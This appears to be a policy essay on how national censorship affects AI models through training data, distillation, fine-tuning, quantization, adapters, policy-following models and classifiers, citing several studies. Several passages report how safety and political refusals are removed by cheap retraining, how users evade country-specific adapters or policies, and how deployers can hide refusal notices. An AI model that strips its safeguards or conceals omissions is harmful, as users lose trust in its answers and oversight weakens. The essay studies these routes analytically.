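A government's restrictions could reach a foreign model through its training data, without any request. *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’* (Osmonbekov, 2026), written for Fortune, describes a *Nature* study by Waight and colleagues. They searched for Chinese state media in CulturaX, a public collection of text for training language models, and identified more than three million documents. Several commercial models, including GPT-4o and two versions of Claude, could reproduce distinctive phrases from state-coordinated media at rates from 3% to nearly 10%, so their training data probably included such material.

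Waight and colleagues then took Llama 2 13B, a Meta model with little or no Chinese state media in its training data, and trained it further on 6,400 news items that the Chinese state had scripted. The new version gave a more favourable answer about China than the original nearly 80% of the time. After training on 64,000 items, the model described China as a democracy, whereas the original had called it an autocracy.

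The researchers couldn't repeat this with commercial models, whose training is mostly secret, so they asked the models the same political questions in Chinese and English. Raters judged the Chinese answer more favourable to China's leaders and institutions 68.8% of the time for Claude Sonnet, 72.6% for GPT-3.5, 84% for GPT-4o and 88.2% for Claude Opus. In a test covering 37 countries, four models also tended to describe countries with less press freedom more favourably in the local language than in English.

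The Llama experiment is the strongest evidence of cause in this area, because the researchers changed the training text and the answers changed. It shows that state media can shift a model's answers, but not that state media produced the slant in GPT-4o or Claude. Chinese text differs from English text in many ways besides propaganda, including what people dare to write. According to Osmonbekov, neither this study nor the Oversight Board's shows that Beijing deliberately manipulated American models. A state that fills its own media with propaganda and silences its critics could have this effect abroad without thinking about AI.

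Foreign speech rules may therefore affect a model even if its developer ignores foreign law. An American developer that follows only American law may still publish weights with a slant from Chinese or Saudi text, and may not notice unless it tests the model in Chinese and Arabic.

### Distillation

Many companies use a Chinese model as the teacher in distillation, which means they train another model, the student, on the teacher's outputs. Unlike a modified copy of the Chinese weights, the student can start from a different model.

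CTGT, a San Francisco company that builds customised models, tested whether political restrictions pass from a teacher model to its student. Albergotti (2026), in *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows*, reports that the company used DeepSeek V4 Flash to train a student model for financial reasoning. It then gave both models 152 pairs of questions, each pairing a question about China with a similar one that didn't mention it. AI models from four companies judged the answers. When asked about detention camps for Uyghurs, the DeepSeek model said there was no evidence that they existed, while the student said there was evidence of "internment-type facilities."

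CTGT had been looking for subliminal learning, in which a student model picks up a teacher model's traits from examples that seem unrelated to them. The censorship didn't carry over, but the test covered only one pair of models and doesn't explain why. Albergotti gives no refusal rates, so it is also hard to tell how large the difference was. CTGT has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells distilled models to financial firms and other regulated businesses, some of which fear inheriting Chinese censorship. However, it doesn't use Chinese models in the products it sells.

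DeepSeek's own distilled models also mostly did not inherit R1's censorship. The company trained six smaller models, based on Qwen and Llama, on about 800,000 examples from R1. Naseh and colleagues gave them the 10,030 questions that R1 had censored, and each model censored between 0.15% and 0.30% of them.

The outcome was very different when they trained a small Qwen model on 1,000 reasoning examples plus some of R1's censored answers about Taiwan. With ten of these answers, the model censored 82% of 200 other questions about Taiwan, and with 30 it censored 95.5%. Its censorship of other sensitive topics also rose. Its scores in mathematics and science hardly changed, so a company that checked only those scores would have missed the censorship.

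Together these results suggest that a student model learns political restrictions mainly when its training examples include restricted answers. A bank that distils a Chinese model's work on option prices probably runs little risk of copying the restrictions. A company that distils the same model into a general chatbot, using examples that include questions about history and politics, could copy them even if only a few dozen answers among thousands are restricted.

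*Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (Rager, Wendler and colleagues, 2025) reports a conflicting result for DeepSeek-R1-70B, which appears to be the largest of the six distilled models. The model refused subjects sensitive to the Chinese Communist Party and gave answers that looked memorised, whereas Naseh and colleagues found almost no censorship in it. Rager and colleagues searched for topics that the model would refuse instead of using a fixed list of questions, which may explain part of the difference. Until someone resolves this conflict, the very low censorship rates for the distilled models are not a safe basis for assuming that a particular one is uncensored.

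Models that start from Chinese weights have a worse record, as the Japanese and Ugandan models built on Qwen showed. These individual cases don't establish a rate, but they show that adapting a model to a new language or market won't necessarily remove its political slant.

### Retraining and compression

A company can remove political restrictions from a model by training it further. The American search company Perplexity retrained R1 for this purpose and published the result as R1-1776. Naseh and colleagues put their 10,030 questions to it and found no refusals or stock answers of the kind R1 had given. Perplexity's own tests had also found the model free of political censorship.

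Rager and colleagues tested a smaller version, Perplexity-R1-1776-70B. The retraining still worked in the uncompressed model, but a compressed copy again gave refusals in line with the Chinese Communist Party. Compression here means storing each weight less precisely, as one of 256 possible values, so the model needs less memory and can run on cheaper machines. Retraining may have changed some weights by amounts so small that rounding erased them, though the result doesn't establish this.

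This finding covers one model and one form of compression, so it can't show how often restrictions return. But compressed copies are common, especially among people who can't afford large machines. A school that read about Perplexity's success and installed a compressed copy might get some of the original restrictions back. Anyone who relies on a "decensored" model needs to test the copy they will run, and test it again after compressing or otherwise changing it.

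The discovery also shows that testing with a fixed list can miss refusals. Perplexity had found nothing wrong using its list, but a search for unexpected refusals found a substantial number. Soft censorship is even harder to rule out, because the tester has to know what a complete answer would contain.

### Safety refusals

Training produces both safety refusals and political refusals, so people can remove both in much the same way. CTGT didn't test whether its student had kept DeepSeek's safety refusals. Albergotti argues that if censorship is this easy to strip out, protection against uses such as hacking will be too. The House chairmen's report gives a more direct example, the Zhipu model that lost most of its refusals for a few thousand dollars.

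A developer therefore can't promise that either kind of restriction will last in every copy. This is a problem for anyone who wants every country's models to share a small set of safety refusals, because the people most determined to get around those refusals can do so.

A political slant may last longer than a safety refusal. Someone who is refused help with a weapon can look for an altered copy of the model, but people who get a slanted answer may never notice the slant.

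## Whether one model can follow different laws in different countries

A developer that wants a Thai rule to apply only in Thailand can publish a separate version of the model, or a small add-on, for each country. It can also train one model to follow a written policy supplied with each request, or leave the model unchanged and have a separate classifier apply the policy. A company that runs its own service can use any of these designs, but with open weights, whoever downloads the files chooses which version, add-on or policy to use.

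### National versions and adapters

To make a national version, the developer copies a finished base model. Lawyers list what the country's law forbids, and annotators write or rate answers to borderline requests. The developer then trains the copy to favour the answers the annotators approved, tests it, and publishes it, for example as the German edition.

Training a separate edition for each country is the most expensive design, because the developer repeats the work for every country and again whenever a law changes. In *Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment*, Jiang, Khodabande and colleagues (2026) describe the usual cycle, in which the developer collects new human judgements, retrains the reward model (the program that scores answers during training) and then trains the main model again. Even after an update, anyone who keeps the old German edition still has the old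 restrictions, and a user in Munich who dislikes the German edition can download the Brazilian one.

Training a model on a country's safety data may not make it respect that country's law. In *Large Language Models' Complicit Responses to Illicit Instructions across Socio-Legal Contexts*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained models on widely used Chinese and American safety datasets and then asked them for help with crimes. Fine-tuning on sample answers from several of the datasets made the models more willing to help. Training on pairs of better and worse answers worked somewhat better, but the overall improvement was small. A German version of a model would probably need examples built from German statutes and cases.

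An adapter is cheaper. It is a small set of extra weights that changes the model's behaviour while the base weights stay as they are. In the most common method, low-rank adaptation, the developer adds a correction to some of the large grids of numbers inside the model. A grid with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns holds about 16.8 million weights. The correction is the product of two thin grids, one 4,096 by 16 and the other 16 by 4,096, so the developer has to train far fewer numbers:

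2 × 4,096 × 16 = 131,072, or about 0.8% of 16.8 million.

Adapters also save storage. Twenty national versions of a 100-gigabyte model would take up 2,000 gigabytes, while one base model and twenty one-gigabyte adapters would take up 120. A website can load the base model once and switch adapters according to the user's country. When Thai law changes, the developer retrains only the Thai adapter.

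But the adapter is a separate file, and the base model runs without it. For the Thai ban to apply only in Thailand, the base model has to be able to write satire about the king, so a user in Bangkok can get that satire by leaving out the adapter. The developer could merge the adapter into the base weights before publishing them, but that would create another national version of the model.

### Policies supplied at run time

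A developer can also train a model to follow whatever written policy it is given. The training uses many different policies, so the model learns to answer a request under one and decline it under another. The deployer then writes a policy for each country, puts the right one in the system instructions, and edits it when the law changes. With adaptive weights, the developer has to know every country's speech law before release, and this approach removes that problem.

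It also leaves open what the model should do when nobody supplies a policy. If the model answers freely, a private copy has no national restrictions, just as with local filters. If the model falls back on the strictest rules, a deployer in Ohio who forgets to supply a policy gets Thai and Chinese restrictions, while a user in Bangkok can escape them by pasting in an American policy.

A classifier separate from the main model applies the policy. In the running example, the American company would look up the user's country and send the classifier that country's policy and the user's request. If the classifier finds no violation, the main model writes an answer. The classifier then checks the answer, and the website shows either the answer or a notice. The main model doesn't need to be trained for each country, but the company has to run a second model for every request.

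| Design | Cost of adding a country | When the law changes | Who can switch the restriction off |
|---|---|---|---|
| National version | High: new training data, training and tests | The developer retrains and republishes the model | Anyone who downloads another version or retrains this one |
| Adapter | Moderate: training data and tests, but a small file | The developer retrains the adapter | Anyone who runs the base model without it |
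| Run-time policy | Low once the model can follow policies | The deployer edits the text | Whoever writes the system instructions |
| Separate classifier | Low, plus the cost of running a second model | The deployer edits the text | Whoever controls the serving layer |

In every row of the last column, the deployer is the person who can switch off the restriction. Deployers include people who run a model at home.

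### Controllable Safety Alignment

*Controllable Safety Alignment* (Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues, 2024) is an early, detailed account of the run-time approach. It argues against giving models one fixed set of refusals for every culture and use, and points out that retraining a model for each group would cost too much. It instead proposes training one model to obey a "safety config", a plain-language description of what the model may and may not write.

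They first tried giving ordinary models a policy and a few examples of how to follow it, but this worked poorly. A Llama model with standard safety training stayed too restrictive, and one without it often broke the policy.

They then built training data in several steps:

1. They took about 40,000 prompts from two public collections and sorted them by kind of risk, such as violence or violation of privacy.
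2. For each prompt, they generated policies that allowed the risks it raised and others that didn't.
3. They had GPT-4o, and a version of it with most of its refusals removed, write several answers under different policies.
4. Language models judged the answers. An answer lost a few points for risky content that the policy allowed, more for failing to address the request, and most for content that the policy forbade.
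5. They paired better and worse answers, 122,000 pairs in all, and trained the model to prefer the better ones.

A refusal scores better than a forbidden answer but worse than a permitted one, so the model learns to answer when a policy allows it.

To test the result, two professional safety testers helped write five policies, with 40 prompts for each. One policy, for a games company, allowed blood and dead bodies but no severed limbs. Human judges found 77% of the retrained Llama model's answers helpful and within the policy, while 8% were helpful but broke it. For a comparison model that received the policy and five examples, the figures were 64.5% and 23.5%.

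Zhang and colleagues also compared their method with a filter. When the comparison model checked its own answers and replaced the bad ones with refusals, 19% of its answers still broke the policy. When humans did the checking, no answers broke the policy, but the share that were helpful and permitted stayed at 64.5%. The policy-trained model wrote more permitted answers than the human-filtered model, but also more forbidden ones.

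A larger automated test included policies about kinds of risk that the researchers had left out of the training. Under policies about risks covered in training, 52% of the answers were helpful and permitted, and 5.2% broke the policy. Under policies that included the unfamiliar risks, the figures were 42.8% and 8%. A newly passed speech law is more like an unfamiliar policy, so the weaker result is the better guide. The policies that Zhang and colleagues quote are also house rules for organisations, which are easier to apply than a statute that depends on whether a statement could disturb the public peace.

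Violations were most common when a policy allowed only part of a request. Many real disputes involve such requests, including the Hamburg teacher's for sample propaganda.

Zhang and colleagues wrote that developers should never expose the controllable model directly to end users, because someone could give it a harmful policy. Instead, an authorised person at, say, the games company proposes a policy, the model's provider reviews and corrects it, and the company's users get access only to the model with that policy in place. This condition rules out an open release, because nobody can enforce the review on a downloaded copy. A developer could reduce the danger by training the model to refuse a few requests, such as for help with nerve agents, whatever the policy says, but people can remove those refusals by further training.

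### Successors that read a policy

Jiang and colleagues, from Johns Hopkins University and Meta, cite differing "legal jurisdictions" as one reason safety rules can't be the same everywhere. They built a reward model that reads a written policy before it scores an answer. To make it sensitive to the wording, they wrote stricter and looser versions of the same rule and trained it to give an answer a lower safety score under the stricter one.

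The reward model reached an F1 score of 94.6% on the test set that Zhang and colleagues wrote and 75.8% on another set, DynaBench. F1 balances missed violations against false alarms. A developer could use such a reward model to train national versions more cheaply, by describing the German rules in writing instead of hiring annotators to label new answers. The developer would still have to train and publish each version. The gap between the two scores also suggests that accuracy depends a lot on the rules.

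Most other recent work has gone into classifiers. In 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, an open-weight classifier that comes in two sizes, with 20 billion and 120 billion weights according to *Runtime Verification of Multiple Natural Language Criteria for Agent Governance* (2026). It reasons about a written policy supplied by the deployer, then returns a label and an explanation. *PolicyGuard* (2026) describes a typical use in a tool that checks what people type into coding assistants. Before a request reaches the main model, the tool sends it to gpt-oss-safeguard as the user's message, with the policy file as system instructions, and gets back a decision and the relevant categories. A website could do the same with a policy file written for Germany or Thailand.

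DynaGuard, which has eight billion weights, works similarly. In *SafePyramid* (2026), a benchmark for such classifiers, it receives a numbered list of rules and a transcript, and ends its reply with "PASS" or "FAIL".

*OpenGuardrails* (2025) describes a platform on which every request can carry its own policy, so consecutive requests from Munich and Bangkok could follow different rules without a restart. The deployer chooses which categories to block and how sensitive the classifier should be, whereas Alibaba's Qwen3Guard offers only a strict and a loose mode. But blocking a category as broad as "political" to comply with Thailand's Article 112 would also remove lawful discussion of Thai elections.

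Some rules are easier to explain with examples than with definitions. *Case as Judge* (2026) presents a system that compares new content with a library of past cases. When a policy changes, the operator relabels cases or adjusts their thresholds without changing the underlying models. The approach suits speech law fairly well, because the operator could add a court ruling on an insulting poem to the library as a new case.

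A classifier can read a policy correctly and still miss what people mean. Even with a perfect translation of Article 112, for example, it could miss a nickname for the king. *LionGuard 2* (2025) reports that the classifier of the same name, which the Singapore government uses, caught unsafe content in local slang that had got past both a language model's own safety training and OpenAI's moderation tool. *TWGuard* (2026) similarly argues, for Taiwan, that support for a language doesn't ensure good results in its regional varieties. Local training helps, but LionGuard's developers plan to retrain it as local needs change, which reduces the savings.

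Neumann and Turk (2026) argue in *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* that a policy in a prompt can't fully govern a language model's behaviour. This limit applies to all of these systems, so a legislature that wants near-certain compliance would have to accept some errors or require a human to check difficult cases.

### Which country's law to load

Each of these designs needs a way to determine which country's rules apply. In *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026) survey ways to make AI systems comply with law and treat the choice of country as an open question. They list several possible tests: where the system operates, where its servers are, where its developer, deployer or user is, and where the people affected by its actions are. They also ask who should choose among these tests, since legislators, courts, developers and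 users all have some claim to decide.

In the running example of satire about the Thai king, Chinese law applies if the test is the developer's location, American law if it is the deployer's or the server's, and German or Thai law if it is the user's. If the test is the location of the person affected, most obviously the king, Thai law applies whoever asks. A technical system can apply whichever test people choose, but it can't settle which one to use.

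Server location is a particularly poor test of which country's law a model should follow. Middle East AI News' *OpenAI now offers inference residency to UAE enterprise users* reports that OpenAI can now process requests from business and education customers in the United Arab Emirates. A customer's employee travelling in London might therefore get an answer from a server in the UAE. People who run a model on their own laptops take the server with them when they travel abroad.

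Kolt and colleagues suggest that a system could work out the applicable law from live location data, information about the user or deployer, and contracts that specify a jurisdiction. It could then look up the rules in a regularly updated legal database. They call for tests of how accurately systems can do this. Their case for obeying the law rests mainly on its legitimacy in democracies, where people make it through accountable institutions, so it gives little support to having a model enforce every national ban in the database.

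### Language as a clue

Without location data, a model may guess the user's country from their language. Wang and Suresh (2026) tested this in *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?* with 60 short questions that named no country and covered subjects such as taxes, pensions and legal protection for free expression. They asked seven American and Chinese models each question in English and Chinese, with three kinds of system instructions, and a bilingual researcher labelled the country that each of the 2,520 answers assumed.

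When the instructions demanded a single answer, 74.5% of the answers in the English tests assumed American rules and 53.3% of those in the Chinese tests assumed Chinese rules. All seven models showed this tendency, whichever country they came from. Without added instructions, the models more often compared several countries or kept to general principles, but the difference between the languages remained. Wang and Suresh ran three of the models, all open-weight, locally, so hidden instructions from a provider can't explain the result for those three.

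The study measured which country's law a model describes, not which law it obeys, and the two could differ. Still, its results are a reason not to select restrictions by language. Wang and Suresh recommend that a model ask where the user is or state which country its answer covers. Asking works well for tax questions, where users want the right rules, but less well for banned speech, because users who know why the model is asking can name another country.

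Even when the country is known, a model may misapply its law. In the main part of their study, Wang and colleagues used Chinese and American court judgments to write 5,747 requests for help with illegal acts, covering 269 offences. They tested ten models, some in two modes. The table shows how often some of the models avoided helping, and how often they correctly identified the legal risk.

| Model | Avoided helping, Chinese cases | Avoided helping, US cases | Identified the legal risk, Chinese cases | Identified the legal risk, US cases |
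|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 8B, without reasoning | 71.7% | 49.6% | 41.2% | 35.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 55.7% | 53.2% | 59.3% | 55.4% |
| GPT-4o | 57.2% | 57.2% | 7.0% | 14.9% |
| o3-mini | 60.4% | 71.4% | 2.9% | 4.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82.2% | 66.7% | 74.2% | 51.9% |

The results don't clearly show that models follow their home law best. Qwen did much better on the Chinese cases, but so did Google's Gemini, and DeepSeek's R1 showed almost no difference. The Chinese and American requests were also based on different crimes, so the gaps can't show how a model would treat the same request under each country's law. A low score for identifying the risk may mean only that the model refused without explaining why. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may have more legal knowledge. The results do show that a model's general training was a poor substitute for a specific policy.

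### The deployer's word

A downloaded model can't look up a user's network address as a website can, so it relies on the deployer to state where it is being used. If the deployer writes in the system instructions that the user is in Canada, the model can't independently check this.

An honest deployer that knows the user's country can tell the model which country that is, but could also install a classifier. Jurisdiction-conditional weights add the most when the deployer gives the right country and wants more than a yes-or-no filter, as the school in Munich might when a teacher needs a short annotated sample. They add very little when the user writes the system instructions and wants to avoid the local law.

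A developer could ask for proof of location, such as a signed certificate from a trusted service. But the software around the model would have to check this proof, and a user who controls that software can delete the check.

### One million requests

Even a good-faith attempt to judge users' location can restrict many people outside the country where the ban applies. In a hypothetical case, a model receives one million borderline requests for something that one country bans, and 1% of them, or 10,000, come from that country. The model judges correctly 95% of the time whether a request comes from there.

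It restricts 9,500 of the 10,000 requests from the country and misses 500. The other 990,000 requests come from places where the answer is lawful, and the model misjudges 5% of them:

990,000 × 0.05 = 49,500.

It therefore restricts 59,000 requests in total, and only about 16% of those restrictions are correct. More than five people lose a lawful answer for each person whose own country bans it. The reason is that so few of the requests come from the country with the ban, so a small error rate among everyone else produces a large number of mistakes. Better location data helps a great deal:

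| Location judged correctly | Restricted correctly | Missed | Restricted wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 9,500 | 500 | 49,500 |
| 99% | 9,900 | 100 | 9,900 |
| 99.9% | 9,990 | 10 | 990 |

The model has to be right 99% of the time before even half of its restrictions are correct.

The example assumes that mistakes are equally likely in both directions, but a deployer can change that. Suppose the deployer applies the ban only when the evidence of location is strong, and the model then catches 80% of the requests from the country but misjudges only 0.5% of the others. The model would restrict 8,000 requests correctly and 4,950 wrongly. A government that wanted every banned answer stopped would prefer to apply the ban even when the evidence is weak.

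The result also depends on the country's share of the requests. If 30% of a million requests came from the country with the ban, 95% accuracy would produce 285,000 correct restrictions and 35,000 wrong ones. Small countries' bans therefore cause the most wrong restrictions abroad for each correct one at home.

Even the 95% system is a large improvement over a refusal built into every copy. That refusal would deny a lawful answer to all 990,000 people outside the country, twenty times as many as the 95% system would.

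### OpenAI's localization rules

OpenAI has published the most explicit rules for adapting a model to different countries, and they cover services it runs itself. *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (6 February 2026) says that governments want AI systems that use local languages, respect local laws and reflect local values, but that few countries can develop a leading model of their own. OpenAI was already testing a version of ChatGPT for students in Estonia that used the local curriculum, and was considering pilots elsewhere.

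Some of the limits apply wherever OpenAI's models run. OpenAI will not allow their use for severe harms such as persecution or mass surveillance, or for manipulation and the erosion of people's participation in civic life. It makes further promises for its own consumer products, such as ChatGPT. Localization may change the language or tone of an answer but not the "substance or balance of facts". If the law requires OpenAI to leave something out, it will disclose in that response what type of information is missing and why, and it will also identify anything it has added.

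The promise about facts has an exception. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the public document that describes how its models should behave, bars localization from overriding its binding rules "except as it relates to legal compliance". A legal ban can therefore remove facts from an answer, with the notice as the safeguard. The *Model Spec* encourages but does not require companies that build on OpenAI's models to follow the consumer promises. In March 2026, *Our approach to the Model Spec*, also from OpenAI, mentioned a further commitment never to use system messages to intentionally compromise objectivity in OpenAI's own products.

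*OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi's G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version* (Albergotti, 2026), published the day OpenAI posted the rules, reported a project that could test them. OpenAI was working with G42, an AI company whose chairman is the UAE's national security adviser, to fine-tune a version of ChatGPT for the UAE government. This version would be fluent in the local Arabic dialect and might restrict some content. One person who had worked on the project said the UAE hoped the chatbot would follow a political line consistent with the monarchy's.

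OpenAI also planned to keep offering the global ChatGPT in the UAE, where it would follow local law in its answers and show a notice when a restriction applied. According to Albergotti, retraining a whole model for each market would cost too much, so OpenAI adds new layers, which resemble an adapter, to an existing model in post-training.

A government version that followed the monarchy's line would be hard to reconcile with the promise about the balance of facts. But that promise covers products that OpenAI offers directly to consumers, and a system for government staff may fall outside it. The limits on manipulation and persecution would still apply, but they are much vaguer, and an answer that omits criticism of the ruling family might not breach them.

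OpenAI's ties to Abu Dhabi have since grown. On 2 November 2026 it signed agreements there on energy, government and investment, according to Al-Monitor's *OpenAI's Altman signs UAE energy, government deals amid Gulf funding push* (2026). The National's *Abu Dhabi agrees OpenAI deals to transform government services and education* (2026) also mentions education. In *OpenAI deal to cut Abu Dhabi government processing times*, Essaid (2026) reports that, according to a senior official, the partnership began early in the year, around the time news of the special ChatGPT appeared. It is unclear whether that version is part of these agreements or in use at all.

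### Which promises could survive in open weights

OpenAI can keep its promises about ChatGPT because it controls the service, but a developer that made the same promises about downloadable weights could keep only some of them.

A developer could promise that the weights it publishes don't slant facts to suit a government, and outsiders could test the released files to check. But the promise couldn't cover copies that someone else had retrained or given new instructions. A promise to prevent mass surveillance would be even weaker, because the developer couldn't cut off a customer who used the model for it.

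It is partly possible to tell users what the model left out. The developer could train the model to add a notice whenever a supplied policy makes it withhold something, and could include sample policies that name the law behind each rule. This would work better than asking the model to explain refusals it learned in training, since the Oversight Board found such explanations unreliable. A policy in the system instructions at least gives the model the relevant rule.

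A deployer could still keep the restriction but remove the notice by adding an instruction not to mention the policy. The user would then get soft censorship with no sign of it. A country that wanted to keep the notices would have to require deployers by law to include them. The developer could help by publishing the policies it trained the model on and making the notice the default, so that a deployer would have to remove it deliberately.

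### A control that governments could use

Some of the people who oppose worldwide restrictions may also oppose these designs, because they make it easier for governments to order censorship. At present, a small state that wants a model to follow its official history has to pay for training or accept a crude filter. With a policy-following model, an official could write a page of instructions in an afternoon. Developers would also lose the kind of excuse Yahoo gave the Paris court, that it had no way to block only French visitors, because a developer that advertises support for national policies could hardly tell a government that supporting its policy is impossible.

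A policy-following model can also change a story to fit a policy, which a filter can't do. Zhang and colleagues tested a policy for a publisher in Arab and Islamic regions that ruled out alcoholic drinks. When they asked for a story about someone who opens a bar, the model wrote about a character who decided to serve juice, coffee and tea. That result suits the publisher, but under another policy the model could write a fluent account of the June 1989 Tiananmen crackdown that leaves out the deaths.

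The reply is that these designs keep each restriction in its own territory. In the million-request example, even a fairly inaccurate system spares 95% of the people whom a universal refusal would affect. Models that behave the same way for everyone have done little to protect free speech either. Llama 4 Maverick, for example, refused to criticise Thailand's king.

But whoever writes the policy decides where it applies, and the technology doesn't limit it to one country's territory. Thailand already claims that Article 112 covers insults made abroad. A government with enough influence over a company could ask it to apply the policy to the country's citizens everywhere, or to anyone who writes in the country's language. People under strict censorship could still run open models themselves, as Albergotti expects some to do, but only if the unrestricted weights stayed available.

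How much new power a government gains depends on the design. Chinese services already filter both questions and answers, and anyone can download a classifier that applies a written policy. A developer that refuses to make its own model controllable therefore does very little to limit governments' ability to block answers, but it does deny them a model that rewrites answers as they instruct. For open weights, this favours a model without national speech rules and a separate classifier with a published policy. A classifier that only blocks will sometimes frustrate the teacher in Hamburg, who needed a careful partial answer, but a blocked answer is much easier to notice than a rewritten one.
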